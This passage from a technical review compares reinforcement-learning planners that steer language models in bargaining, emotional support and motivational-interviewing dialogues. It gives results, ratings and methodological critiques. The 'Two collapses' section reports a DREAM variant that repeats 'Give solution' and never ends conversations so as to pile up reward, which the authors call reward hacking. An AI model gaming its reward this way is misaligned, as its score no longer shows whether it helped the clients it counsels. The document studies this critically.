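Imitation made the buyer close far more deals on slightly worse terms. Reinforcement learning then improved the terms by about 60% but lost a few deals. With an average gain of 0.55 per deal, the final policy could have closed as few as 41% of its negotiations and still matched the imitation-only policy's average gain. Someone who badly needs a mattress would not accept that trade-off, so a designer who cares about reaching agreement has to reward it separately.

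The mattress negotiation shows how the policy gets its price. The unconstrained buyer named its $135 budget at once, repeated it until the seller refused for good, and then exchanged goodbyes with the seller until the turns ran out. PPDPP's buyer first asked for a lower price in general terms, then chose "disagree with a proposal" three times in a row, and then accepted $137.50. The three refusals are nearly identical, and each gives $135 as the buyer's limit. In the last, the buyer called $135 the maximum it could pay, but it accepted the higher price on the next turn. This is only one conversation, but it supports the suspicion that a policy that repeats a move will make the language model repeat itself.

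Holding out also lowered the training reward. The seller had already offered $140, a gain of 0.67. Waiting two more turns for $137.50 added 0.17 to the gain, but the penalty of 0.1 per turn subtracted 0.2. The reported score leaves out this penalty, so it makes holding out look better than the training reward does.

The policy controls when the buyer makes an offer, but the language model chooses the amount, so it is hard to say how much of the price is due to the policy. When Deng and colleagues used Vicuna or Llama 2 as the language model instead of GPT-3.5, the buyer gained more but fewer negotiations ended in a deal. They suggest that GPT-3.5 compromises more readily because the instruction lets it pick a price that suits the conversation.

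### What human raters compared

Three annotators compared PPDPP with three of the prompted planners on 100 dialogues sampled from bargaining and emotional support. For bargaining, they judged which buyer was more coherent and which was more natural, meaning human-like. PPDPP won more often than it lost each time:

| PPDPP compared with | Coherence, wins and losses | Naturalness, wins and losses |
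|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert | 22% and 12% | 14% and 7% |
| ProCoT | 17% and 15% | 9% and 6% |
| ICL-AIF | 39% and 12% | 25% and 3% |

Most comparisons of naturalness were ties, including 85% of those with ProCoT, as expected given that GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences for all four systems. The clear exception was ICL-AIF, whose buyer tended to work through its three suggestions regardless of how the seller answered.

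In emotional support, PPDPP did better than Ask-an-Expert at giving suggestions (52% wins and 12% losses) and overall (34% and 24%), but worse at comforting (14% and 27%). Deng and colleagues note that most of the expert model's advice was to show empathy. Its advice may also have helped by being specific, since an instruction that mentions the patient's actual problem gives the language model more to respond to warmly. In the job-loss case, the expert model's advice was to explore the patient's anxiety and fear about losing the job, while PPDPP could only send the same general sentence it sends for every patient.

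The annotators' ratings suggest that a learned policy leaves the text at least as natural and coherent as other ways of guiding GPT-3.5 do. Because the comparison did not include GPT-3.5 without guidance, we can't tell from them whether guidance of any kind made the text less fluent.

### The same policy with newer models

Some of the later figures for PPDPP repeat earlier measurements. In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), the language model proposes moves and a learned policy picks among them. The paper's main table lists PPDPP's exact scores from 2024 next to systems that use newer models. It also labels PPDPP's writing model as Vicuna 13B, although those scores were obtained with GPT-3.5. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a better planner with that of a better writing model.

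Others did run the policy again, with less favorable results. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) allowed up to ten turns and reports that PPDPP scored 0.664 and 0.709 on two measures of success in emotional support. In persuading someone to donate to charity, PPDPP scored 0.266 and 0.463. Rakib and colleagues list the 0.463 in a table where the unconstrained model scores 0.468.

Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Principles*, argue that GPT-3.5 had been too lenient as a simulated user and judge. They replaced it with GPT-4o, which counted a conversation as successful only if it resolved the patient's core problem, and whose judgments were closer to people's. In emotional support, the success rate of an unconstrained GPT-3.5 fell from 0.7692 in the original experiment to 0.4154. PPDPP reached 0.5077 and an unconstrained GPT-4o reached 0.5583. The results table doesn't show which model wrote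 PPDPP's sentences, so it is unclear which unconstrained system PPDPP should be compared with. If GPT-3.5 wrote them, the policy still raised the success rate by about nine percentage points, but switching to GPT-4o without the policy raised it by about 14.

The same experiment showed that the policy did little planning. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of its choices, which is 0 if a policy always makes the same move and 2.08 if it uses eight moves equally often. PPDPP's entropy in emotional support was 0.07. If it used only two moves, that would mean choosing one of them about 99% of the time. In donation persuasion its entropy was 1.03, still well below the 2.60 of Proactive and ProCoT. Kim and colleagues attribute the narrowing to reinforcement learning. This is plausible because the method rewards a move for every successful conversation it appears in, so a move that is frequent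 early in training becomes even more frequent.

Such a policy is very predictable, but a designer could get nearly the same behaviour by writing its most frequent move into the prompt. The collapse may not happen in every training run, since the policy in the 2024 job-loss conversation chose three different moves in three turns. Still, the collapse shows that a good success rate doesn't prove a policy has learned to plan.

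Two teams compared PPDPP with an unconstrained model, using the same language model to write the replies in both systems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *METRO*, kept GPT-3.5 and tested each system on 200 simulated users with different personalities and ways of making decisions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, used GPT-5.5 and the smaller open model Qwen3-14B, with 100 test conversations per task of up to 30 turns each. Their emotional-support score combines how much the patient's mood improves with how workable the plan is. The teams used different simulated users and judges, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

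| Study | Writing model | Task and measure | Unconstrained | PPDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Donation, success | 0.620 | 0.730 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Bargaining, deals closed | 0.185 | 0.250 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Bargaining, buyer's gain | 0.154 | 0.150 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Emotional support, score | 0.539 | 0.540 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Donation, commitments | 0.390 | 0.350 |
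| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Bargaining, buyer's gain | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Emotional support, score | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Donation, commitments | 0.450 | 0.430 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Bargaining, buyer's gain | 0.484 | 0.489 |

The policy still helps GPT-3.5 win donations and close deals, but with GPT-5.5 the differences are too small to be meaningful (two commitments out of 100 in the donation task, and a deal rate of 67% compared with 66%). GPT-5.5's own planning ability is probably not the full explanation, because the policy also hardly helped Qwen3-14B, which scored lower than GPT-5.5 in all three tasks and so had more room to improve. Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from short conversations and a lenient judge.

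The best result for PPDPP comes from a small test with people. Yang and colleagues had five volunteers, drawn from their own group and academic colleagues, talk to each system twelve times. With GPT-3.5 generating the replies, adding the policy raised the success rate in the donation task from 33% to 63%, and the share of bargaining conversations that ended in a deal from 28% to 38%. The buyer's average gain fell from 0.285 to 0.215, whereas in the original experiment reinforcement learning had improved prices but reduced the number of deals. Five such volunteers are a poor sample of the public, but the effect on donations is too large to dismiss.

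The policy adapts less well to a new task than its "plug-and-play" name suggests. When Yang and colleagues used the bargaining policy to choose moves in the donation task, success fell from 0.730 to 0.645, not much above the unconstrained model's 0.620. ProCoT, in which the language model chooses the move, improved from 0.680 to 0.755 when it was given the bargaining moves instead of the donation ones. Unlike a trained classifier, which can only apply what it learned in training, a language model can work out what a bargaining move might mean in a conversation about charity. Deng and colleagues intended designers to train a new policy for each application, so this is a harder test than the system was built for.

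None of these experiments had people compare PPDPP's text directly with the unconstrained model's. Ma and colleagues came closest. GPT-5.5 wrote the text for both systems, and five annotators compared each system's text with that of a Qwen3-14B model trained to both choose its moves and word them. The score is the share of comparisons Qwen won minus the share it lost. For naturalness, Qwen scored −0.10 against the unconstrained model in bargaining and −0.09 in the donation task, but only −0.04 and −0.03 against PPDPP, so the policy may have made GPT-5.5 sound slightly less natural. In comforting, Qwen scored +0.29 against the unconstrained model and +0.17 against PPDPP, so the policy may have helped there. The confidence intervals overlap in every case, and any loss of fluency was too small to establish with 100 dialogues per task.

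## Choosing the phase of the conversation

PPDPP chooses one move at a time and doesn't track the stage a conversation has reached. Counsellors care about the stage because a move that helps at one point can do harm at another. A plan for next week is useful to a smoker who has decided to quit but irritates one who hasn't. DREAM therefore uses a master policy to choose the phase and a sub-policy to choose the moves within it. Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune first described this design in *Tailored Conversations beyond LLMs* (2025), and their DREAM article of June 2026 describes it more fully. In simulation, the system earned more reward than an unconstrained model, although the comparison used very few conversations. Removing parts of the system led to two kinds of failure, including one in which the counsellor only offered solutions.

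### Four phases and three kinds of client

Motivational interviewing has four phases. During engaging, the counsellor builds rapport. During focusing, counsellor and client work out what the problem is and where it comes from. Evoking brings out the client's own reasons for change, and planning turns them into concrete steps. The order is loose, since a smoker who has agreed to a plan and then loses heart may need more evoking, and rapport needs some attention throughout.

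DREAM also distinguishes three client profiles by readiness to change. "Open to Change" clients are willing from the start. "Resistant to Change" clients would rather carry on as they are. "Receptive" clients begin with little motivation and gain some during the session.

These profiles come from Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune's *EMMI* (2024), an analysis of 285 videos in which actors play counsellors and clients. The team scored each client utterance as 1 for change talk, −1 for sustain talk and 0 for anything else. A clustering algorithm then grouped clients whose scores rose and fell in similar ways. Three groups fitted best, but their silhouette score was only 0.17. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are well separated, so the three profiles overlap heavily and a real client could easily fall between two of them.

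### A policy that chooses policies

The master policy picks one of six sub-policies, which then chooses the counsellor's moves for three turns. If mₜ is the master's state at turn t, sₜ is the sub-policy's state, θ is the master policy and ψ is a sub-policy, the rule is

Aₜ = θ(mₜ) if t is a multiple of 3, and otherwise Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁

aₜ = ψ[Aₜ](sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the number of the active sub-policy and aₜ is the move. All six sub-policies choose from the same 13 moves. Eight serve the task: reflecting, asking for facts, asking how the client feels now, asking for consent, giving medical information, offering a solution, making a plan together, and encouraging the client to look at things differently. The other five are social and include empathic reactions, praise for progress and greetings.

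The two levels make long-range planning a smaller problem. A conversation ends when the counsellor makes a closing move or after 20 counsellor turns, so the master chooses at most seven times, at turns 0, 3, 6, ..., 18. With six options each time, there are 6⁷ = 279,936 possible sequences. A single policy choosing among 13 moves on each of 20 turns has 13²⁰, or about 2 × 10²², possible sequences.

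DREAM has six sub-policies for four phases because its designers did not assign sub-policies to phases in advance. Galland and colleagues let training shape the sub-policies, then named each one after the moves it used most. Sub-policy 5 mixed engaging and focusing, sub-policy 3 mixed focusing and planning, and sub-policy 4 was mainly evoking. A "phase" in DREAM is therefore a learned habit of choosing certain moves, which may not match a phase in a counselling textbook. This limits an engineer's control, because it is easy to check that sub-policy 3 is active but there is no direct way to select planning.

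The sub-policies receive a summary of the last few turns, but the master receives only three numbers, which count how often the client has shared personal information, expressed a feeling, and come to a realisation. These counts stand in for how well the counsellor knows the client's situation, how engaged the client is, and how far evoking has progressed. The master doesn't receive counts of change talk or sustain talk, or the turn number, so it can't distinguish a client who opened up in six turns from one who took eighteen.

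An advantage of such a small state is that people can inspect the master completely. Its two-layer network has three inputs, 32 hidden units and six outputs, for a total of 326 parameters, while PPDPP's classifier has about 355 million. If each of the three input counts stays between 0 and 5, a table of 216 rows would list everything the master might do, much like NJFun's table of 42 rows.

### Points for opening up in the right order

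The reward depends only on what the client does. Change talk earns 5 points and sustain talk costs 5, because earlier research links the former to later changes in behaviour and the latter to poorer results of treatment. Much larger rewards go to the goal of the current phase:

| Phase | Rewarded client move | Points each time | Moves on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Expressing a positive or negative feeling | 50 | Two feelings |
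| Focusing | Sharing personal information | 100 | Two pieces of information |
| Evoking | Coming to a realisation | 150 | Two realisations |
| Planning | Planning a change | 200 | (last phase) |

The amounts increase because the later goals are harder to reach. None of the nine client moves is for planning, so the 200 points are presumably for a client's statement of willingness to change after the other goals are complete. The same statement earns only 5 points earlier in the conversation.

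Here is how the points might add up for the smoker with the balcony in an invented conversation, assuming that a move counts towards a phase only while that phase is active.

| What the client tells the counsellor | Label | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cigarette brings a pang of guilt | Negative feeling | +50 | 50 |
| The ten minutes outside are not negotiable | Sustain talk | −5 | 45 |
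| It is calm on the balcony | Positive feeling | +50 | 95 |
| It comes to about ten a day, mostly after work | Personal information | +100 | 195 |
| There are two children and a grandmother in the flat | Personal information | +100 | 295 |
| It would be good to stop before the summer | Change talk | +5 | 300 |
| Perhaps the quiet matters more than the cigarette | Realisation | +150 | 450 |

A second realisation would bring the total to about 600, and the first step of a plan would bring it to 800. The single statement in favour of quitting adds only a tenth as much as a feeling does, so it hardly affects the total, even though the counselling method is meant to produce such change talk.

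On the example's scale, the unconstrained model's mean of 235 is roughly what a conversation earns when the client has expressed two feelings and shared one piece of information. The full system's mean of 394 lies between the end of focusing, at 300, and the first realisation, at 450, so the average DREAM conversation did not reach the planning phase as the reward defines it. Some conversations may have reached it, but probably a minority. A conversation that finishes the evoking phase earns 600 points and can lose at most 70 to sustain talk in the 14 remaining turns, so it ends with at least 530. If the published standard deviation of 132 describes single conversations, fewer than half can have scored that much whatever the shape of the distribution, and only about 15% would have if the scores were normally distributed.

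All of these points depend on a classifier's labels. In *EMMI*, Galland and colleagues tested the labelling method on 500 client turns. The F1 score was 0.80 for willingness to change but only 0.63 for realisations, which are worth 150 points each. The reference labels were also uncertain. One team member labelled the turns twice, a week apart, and the two sets agreed with a kappa of only 0.65.

### How the two levels learn

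Both levels learn by soft actor-critic, a method that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The policy maximises

J(π) = Σ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the policy's choices and α sets how much entropy is worth. A policy trained in this way tries to earn reward while acting as randomly as it can afford to, which helps it to keep exploring. As *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes, the ordinary objective returns when α falls to zero. The method can also learn from turns that an older version of the policy produced. DREAM's designers needed this economy, because the language model that plays the client is slow. Training took 16 hours and 18,655 conversations.

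Each of the 41 training rounds uses one randomly drawn client profile. The program first copies the master policy. It holds the master fixed for 150 conversations while the sub-policies learn, then holds the sub-policies fixed for 300 conversations while the copy of the master learns. Five more conversations serve as a test. Because only one level trains at a time, the master doesn't have to learn what a sub-policy is good for while that sub-policy is changing.

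What the copy has learned about one profile then has to improve the original master for all profiles. For this, the designers use model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it to find a starting point from which a little further training goes a long way. For each task i, which in DREAM is a client profile, MAML takes a trial step to reduce that task's loss Lᵢ (in reinforcement learning, the expected reward with its sign reversed):

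θᵢ′ = θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

It then moves the starting point θ so as to reduce the losses measured after those steps:

θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here η and β are step sizes. Ordinary training on a mixture of clients would use Lᵢ(θ) in the second formula, and so would optimize the policy's performance without further training.

The difference between ordinary training and MAML can be large. For example, a master policy might have a single parameter n, the number of turns to spend on rapport. Suppose open clients do best with 2 turns and resistant clients with 12, and the losses are ½(n − 2)² and 4½(n − 12)², so the same error produces nine times the loss with a resistant client. Ordinary training settles at n = 11, while MAML with η = 0.1 settles at n = 3. MAML starts near the optimum for open clients because training with them changes n slowly. From 11, one step with open clients only gets to 10.1. The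 loss for resistant clients is so steep that one step with them moves n from 3 to 11.1. After one step taken separately for each type of client, the combined loss is about 4 from MAML's starting point and 33 from the ordinary one.

DREAM's designers trained and tested it on the same three client profiles, so their tests don't show whether it can adapt to a new kind of client. Finn and colleagues note that researchers generally hold back some tasks for testing. DREAM's designers acknowledge that the system doesn't explicitly adapt to unseen profiles. It also doesn't learn during a conversation, because both levels stay fixed until the conversation ends. For their study with human participants, the designers prepared a separate version for each profile by training the policy for another 100 conversations, and used a questionnaire to decide which version each participant got.

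### Scores from a handful of conversations

The team compared the full system with an unconstrained model and with two reduced versions:

| System | Mean reward ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 235 ± 106 |
| Hierarchy without meta-learning | 233 ± 106 |
| Single policy without hierarchy | 290 ± 169 |
| Full system | 394 ± 132 |

The full system scored 159 points more than the unconstrained model, about the value of one realisation. Galland and colleagues report this difference only as p < 0.1, which falls short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

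The cause is probably the number of test conversations. The unconstrained model's average comes from 100 conversations. For the trained systems, the article reports five conversations per evaluation in one place and five per profile, or 15 in total, in another. Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, gives p ≈ 0.055 if the full system had five conversations and p < 0.001 if it had 15. The published marking fits five. With five conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the full system's average runs from about 230 to 558, which barely includes the unconstrained model's score.

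Each system also had only one training run, because more runs were too expensive. Reinforcement learning can turn out well or badly depending on the random numbers it starts from, so one run of each version can't show how much of the difference between them is luck.

Even a secure difference would need careful interpretation, because DREAM trained for thousands of conversations on exactly the reward that the test measured, while the unconstrained model had no training on it and no description of it. That model was Mistral's Nemo Instruct, with a prompt adapted from *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (2024). The version of the prompt printed for the human study includes instructions to build some rapport and help the client find one tangible step for the coming week. A counsellor who did this well might still score few points, because the scheme gives no points for a plan until the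 client has expressed two feelings, shared two facts and had two realisations. A fairer comparison would have given the same model the scoring rules in its prompt, to test whether a paragraph of instructions could replace DREAM's 16 hours of training.

The comparison between the trained versions is also incomplete because it lacks a single policy trained with meta-learning. Only the master policy uses meta-learning, so removing the hierarchy removes meta-learning too. Without meta-learning, the hierarchical version scored lower than the single policy, so there is no sign that hierarchy helps on its own. It may help in combination with meta-learning, but meta-learning might also have helped a single policy.

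### Two collapses

The version without hierarchy learned to make only one move, "Give solution". This is bad motivational interviewing because, as Galland and colleagues point out, clients should come up with the solutions themselves. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) lists advising with permission among the behaviours that fit the method, but asking for consent is a separate move in DREAM, and this policy never chose it. The writing model may have softened the effect by phrasing solutions as tentative suggestions, since its prompt contains the principles of motivational interviewing, but it would still have made suggestions in every turn.

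The policy nevertheless averaged 290, 55 points more than the unconstrained model, though with so few conversations the gap could easily be due to chance. It could score well because the reward ignores the counsellor's behaviour. A simulated client who hears a solution may respond with a worry, a fact about daily life or a remark that the idea is new, and each can earn points. The policy also never said goodbye, so every conversation ran to the limit of 20 turns. Unlike PPDPP's reward, DREAM's has no penalty per turn, so longer conversations give the policy more chances to score.

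Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for entropy, which should discourage this sort of repetition, but the other rewards may have been too large for the bonus to matter. Choosing evenly among 13 moves gives an entropy of ln 13, so at α = 1 the bonus is about 2.6 points per turn, compared with 50 to 200 for a phase goal. Variety would be worthwhile only with a much larger α or smaller rewards.

Without meta-learning, the hierarchical version failed at the other level, because the master policy settled on one dominant sub-policy and the system no longer changed phase. Galland and colleagues attribute this to the order in which clients appear in training. Each round uses a single client profile, so ordinary training can fit the latest profile at the expense of earlier ones. The sub-policy could still vary its moves, so the conversations were not necessarily monotonous, but the system effectively worked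 as a single policy and scored the same as the unconstrained model.

These failures show that a system can be predictable and controllable and still give a client poor counselling. An engineer could predict the solution-giving counsellor's next move with complete confidence, and the language model might carry it out perfectly every time. A rule-based system can have the same fault, but only if someone writes the bad rule. Here the designers wrote a reward that looked sensible, and training on it produced the bad rule.

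The collapse also weakens the main result. If constant advice can earn more points than a model prompted to follow the counselling method, the reward is a poor measure of counselling, and the full system's 394 points alone don't show that it counsels well. Galland and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written reward is open to reward hacking, or earning points in ways that defeat their purpose. They also don't know how much the learned behaviour depends on the particular weights.

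The full system's moves are better evidence. It used engaging moves throughout, focusing moves in the last three quarters, and evoking and planning moves towards the end. This is close to what the textbook recommends, and much better than 20 solutions in a row. But the designers assigned moves to phases by their own rules of thumb, without checking them with trained counsellors. One sub-policy also combines focusing with planning, although evoking is supposed to come between them.

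Galland and colleagues also found that the system, like human counsellors, spent less time engaging open clients before moving on. They credit meta-learning with this personalisation, but there may be a simpler explanation. If open clients talk about their feelings sooner, the master's counts rise sooner, and it would move on earlier even if it treated every client alike. In their preprint, the researchers also caution that they had not tested whether the simulated profiles behave differently.

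### When the client changes direction

The master chooses a sub-policy only every third turn, so it can be late to respond when a client changes direction. Suppose it picks the evoking sub-policy at turn 9, and the smoker answers that their mother went into hospital this morning. The counsellor's moves at turns 10 and 11 still come from the evoking sub-policy, and the master can't switch back to engaging until turn 12, a delay of two turns. The delay would have been one turn if the smoker had mentioned this after turn 10, and there would have been none after turn 11. If clients are equally likely to change direction at any point, the average delay is one counsellor turn.

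The easier learning problem is worth this small drawback. The sub-policy also receives the client's latest label and the gist of the last three utterances, so it can respond with empathy while it waits, if its training has made that likely. Galland and colleagues chose the interval to give each sub-policy time to do something useful without running for too long. More generally, the design is defensible because the master can return to any earlier phase, as a human counsellor would.

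The design permits a return to an earlier phase, but the master has little information that would prompt one. Its three counts can only rise. If a smoker has expressed two feelings, shared two pieces of personal information and had two realisations, and then says, "Forget it, I'm not stopping," the counts stay the same because the master's state leaves out sustain talk like this. The master will choose among the sub-policies with the same probabilities as if the smoker had just asked for a plan. News about a mother in hospital might raise the count of personal information, which is meant to be a sign that focusing is going well.

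The reward doesn't encourage a return to an earlier phase either. A third feeling adds no reward once engaging is complete, so rebuilding rapport increases the total only if it prevents some sustain talk, which is penalised 5 points each time, or leads to a plan later on. The master may still return to an earlier phase because it chooses with some randomness or has learned an order that includes a return, but neither would be a response to the client becoming discouraged.

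A system can avoid the delay by deciding on every turn. The counselling program in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* sends each message through a fixed series of prompts, each needing its own call to a language model. One of them checks whether the client has gone off topic. DREAM could get part of the benefit with less computation if the master also received a count of recent sustain talk, which the classifier already labels. But in *EMMI*, the classifier's F1 score for sustain talk was 0.61, the lowest of the nine client moves.

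## Letting the language model propose the options

PPDPP and DREAM choose from moves that their designers listed before the conversation began, so the right response to the smoker's question about patches and blood-pressure tablets may not be on the list. Some designers therefore have the language model first propose a few moves or complete replies for that point in the conversation, and the policy then ranks them.

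Letting the language model propose the options should make the system more adaptable and more fluent. A language model that has just read the smoker's question will probably propose answering it, so at least one option fits. If the options are complete replies, the system also avoids having to turn a label into a sentence, a step that loses much of the meaning.

The policy can't choose an option that the language model leaves off the shortlist. If the shortlist includes the most useful option 90% of the time, even a policy that ranks options perfectly can choose it in only 90% of turns, and in all of five independent turns only 59% of the time. A model that gives advice too readily may also fill the shortlist with advice. The length of the shortlist, k, determines how much choice the policy has. At k = 1 the language model decides alone, and when k equals the total number of moves the policy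 has as much freedom as PPDPP.

### How DialogXpert picks a move

In DialogXpert, which Rakib and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, a frozen language model proposes options for the policy to choose from, but it picks them from the same fixed lists that PPDPP uses.

Each turn starts with an emotion tracker, in which the language model names the user's current feeling in a word or so and the system adds it to a running record. In an example from Rakib and colleagues, a patient has discovered something about a boyfriend and a best friend and no longer knows whom to trust. The record lists disgust, betrayed and disoriented. The system gives the language model this record, the conversation and the eight moves, and asks for the best four. The model returns reflection of feelings, restatement, reassurance and question, which rules out giving suggestions or information at this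 turn.

A Q-network then scores the four moves. For each one, BERT, an older language model, converts the conversation and the proposed move together into numbers, from which a small three-layer network estimates the total future reward. The highest-scoring move becomes a general instruction, as in PPDPP, and the language model writes the sentence. Training changes only the three-layer network.

DialogXpert's Q-network takes each move as text, so in principle it can score moves that were not in its training data. PPDPP's classifier instead has one output for each move it was trained on.

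### The Q-learning update

Instead of waiting for the end of the conversation as PPDPP does, DialogXpert uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the reward at that turn and the estimate for the next one. After move a in state s, the system receives reward r and reaches state s′. The target for the estimate is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where a′ ranges over the next shortlist. Training reduces the average of

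[Q(s, a) − y]²

over turns that the program has stored and can reuse.

Take the first three moves from the example and give them invented scores:

| Move | Language model's order | Q-network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection of feelings | 1 | 0.55 |
| Restatement | 2 | 0.40 |
| Reassurance | 3 | 0.62 |

The Q-network overrides the language model's choice and selects reassurance. Suppose the same language model, acting as judge, then rates the patient as feeling no better, which gives a reward of −0.5. If the best move on the next shortlist scores 0.90, then with DialogXpert's γ of 0.999 the target is −0.5 + 0.999 × 0.90 = 0.40, so the estimate of 0.62 was too high. If training closed half the gap, reassurance's score would fall to 0.51 and the Q-network would select reflection next time. Real updates are far smaller, with a learning rate of one millionth.

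This method can penalize a poor move even when the conversation later succeeds, which PPDPP does only by averaging over many conversations. But each target relies on another estimate, so errors can spread from one turn to earlier ones.

### Success in two turns

With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, Rakib and colleagues report these success rates and average numbers of turns:

| Version | Bargaining | Emotional support | Tutoring |
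|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.5%, 2.32 turns | 98.8%, 2.31 turns | 99.5%, 2.03 turns |
| Without emotion tracker | 91.4%, 2.75 turns | 96.1%, 3.08 turns | 94.3%, 2.34 turns |
| Without shortlist | 91.7%, 3.31 turns | 92.4%, 3.89 turns | 94.0%, 2.71 turns |
| Without reinforcement learning | 87.5%, 3.64 turns | 94.0%, 3.53 turns | 93.2%, 2.62 turns |

These are the figures from the results table. In the text, the researchers attribute some of the bottom row to removing the shortlist.

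Reinforcement learning adds about five percentage points in emotional support, six in tutoring and ten in bargaining, where it also raises the price score from 0.295 to 0.439. The experiment doesn't include a test of an unconstrained Qwen2.5-14B with the same simulated users, so it doesn't measure how much the whole system improves on the language model alone.

The tutoring results also cast doubt on how much the shortlist contributes. Tutoring has only five moves, so a shortlist of five excludes nothing and should perform the same as no shortlist. Yet Rakib and colleagues report 99.3% success with five options and 94.0% without the shortlist. Either the version without the shortlist also lacked something else, or results vary by several points from run to run. In bargaining, where the shortlist does exclude moves, success rose from 93.1% with two options to 97.1% with four, then fell to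 95.9% with five.

Emotions are easy to track here because the simulated patient's prompt includes an instruction to express its feelings in an emotional way. In the printed conversation, four of its five replies begin with "I feel". The smoker who talks about ten quiet minutes on a balcony gives a tracker much less evidence of emotion. The judge also receives the record of emotions, so removing the tracker may have changed the judge's verdicts as well as the counsellor's choices.

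Success is again judged generously. The printed conversation is the job-loss case that Deng and colleagues used for PPDPP. After five replies, the patient feels relief but says "the fear still gnaws at me like an unhealed wound". The conversation ends there, three turns before the limit, although the counsellor has made no concrete suggestion. Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes stops emotional-support conversations too early. They also note that English and Italian are easy for language models, which makes the two-turn tutoring result less impressive.

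### Half the choices are random

During training, a policy has to try moves that it doesn't yet rate highly. DialogXpert therefore chooses a move at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the top-scoring one. Designers usually turn this exploration off for the final test, but Rakib and colleagues kept ε at 0.5 for it because that gave the best results.

If the random choices are spread evenly over four options, the system follows its own top choice 62.5% of the time, and does so three turns in a row only 24% of the time. This randomness makes a system meant for control much less predictable. An engineer knows the move will come from the shortlist but can't predict which one it will be.

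Another strange result is that randomness helped, with success at about 95% when ε = 0.25. If the Q-network ranked the moves well, following it more often should have improved the results. Perhaps the ranking is only slightly better than chance among four sensible options, or perhaps variety is valuable in itself. The second explanation would fit PPDPP's tendency to collapse into a single move.

Four annotators with backgrounds in computing compared DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 emotional-support dialogues, with Vicuna-13B writing the replies for both. They preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of judgements and PPDPP in 41%, but on suggestions the figures were 48% and 46%. In tutoring, the overall split was 40% to 38%. With so few dialogues, these differences could easily be chance. Nobody rated fluency, and there is little reason to expect a gain, since the general instructions for each move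 are much the same as before. In the printed conversation, all five of the counsellor's replies begin with "It", and two use the word "normal" to comfort.

The evidence on adaptability is a little better. A Q-network trained on a different, larger collection of emotional-support cases succeeded in 99.4% of the original ones, slightly more than the network trained on them. But the two tasks are very similar, and almost everything succeeds on this test, so the result may reflect easy cases rather than good transfer.

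### Google's animal conversations

Years before DialogXpert, Google built a dialogue manager that chose among complete utterances. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in Google Assistant conversations about animals. At each step, programs called content providers offered up to 30 candidates, such as a fact about lions, the sound of a penguin or a quiz question. The manager picked one, received new candidates to follow it, and continued until the reply was long enough. Another program then merged the pieces into smoother text.

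The providers filled in templates or quoted published sources, so no large language model wrote the sentences. Cohen and Boutilier (2023), in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations*, consider this an advantage because it let Google control the source and quality of all the content they provided.

The candidates could differ even when the same situation came up twice, so the team's version of Q-learning stores the candidates available at the next step and takes the maximum over those alone. The target otherwise has the same form as DialogXpert's. The training data came from about 20,000 conversations in which a supervised manager chose the utterance with the best predicted rating at each turn, without looking ahead, and a dozen raters scored each utterance from −3 to 7.

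In December 2021 and January 2022, the team tried eight reinforcement-learning managers on live traffic against a supervised one. Before that, raters had talked to each manager and scored 200 conversations with it. The manager with the lowest score from raters did best with real users, and Google deployed it. The raters' favourite did worst:

| Measure | Deployed manager | Raters' favourite |
|---|---|---|
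| Raters' average score | 5.17 | 6.53 |
| Conversation length | +30% | −0.7% |
| Cooperative answers to questions | +8% | −8% |
| Uncooperative answers | +112% | +41% |
| Explicit positive feedback | +32% | −6% |
| Explicit negative feedback | −18% | +27% |

The percentages are changes relative to the supervised manager. Cohen and colleagues suggest that noisy ratings explain part of the reversal, but noise can't explain much of it. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the gap of 1.36 between the two rater scores is about seven times its standard error. They also suggest, more convincingly, that raters judge the reply in front of them and so favoured the manager that gave less weight to later rewards. With that manager's discount factor γ of 0.8, a reward ten steps later keeps 11% of its value, compared with 60% at the deployed manager's 0.95.

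Uncooperative answers doubled, but from a low base. The deployed manager ended 20% more turns with a question, and the rate of cooperation fell by 9.5%. If every answer was either cooperative or uncooperative, the cooperative share fell from about 89% to 81%. Users said "no" more often because the manager asked them more questions, and they often kept talking about animals anyway.

This is stronger evidence than any simulated conversation can provide, because the users were real and didn't know which manager they were talking to. But the deployed manager was the best of eight, which tends to inflate its results, and Cohen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the live changes. A longer conversation is also a doubtful goal outside entertainment, since the smoker would probably rather get an answer about the tablets in one turn than in four.

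### Fifty replies from ten experts

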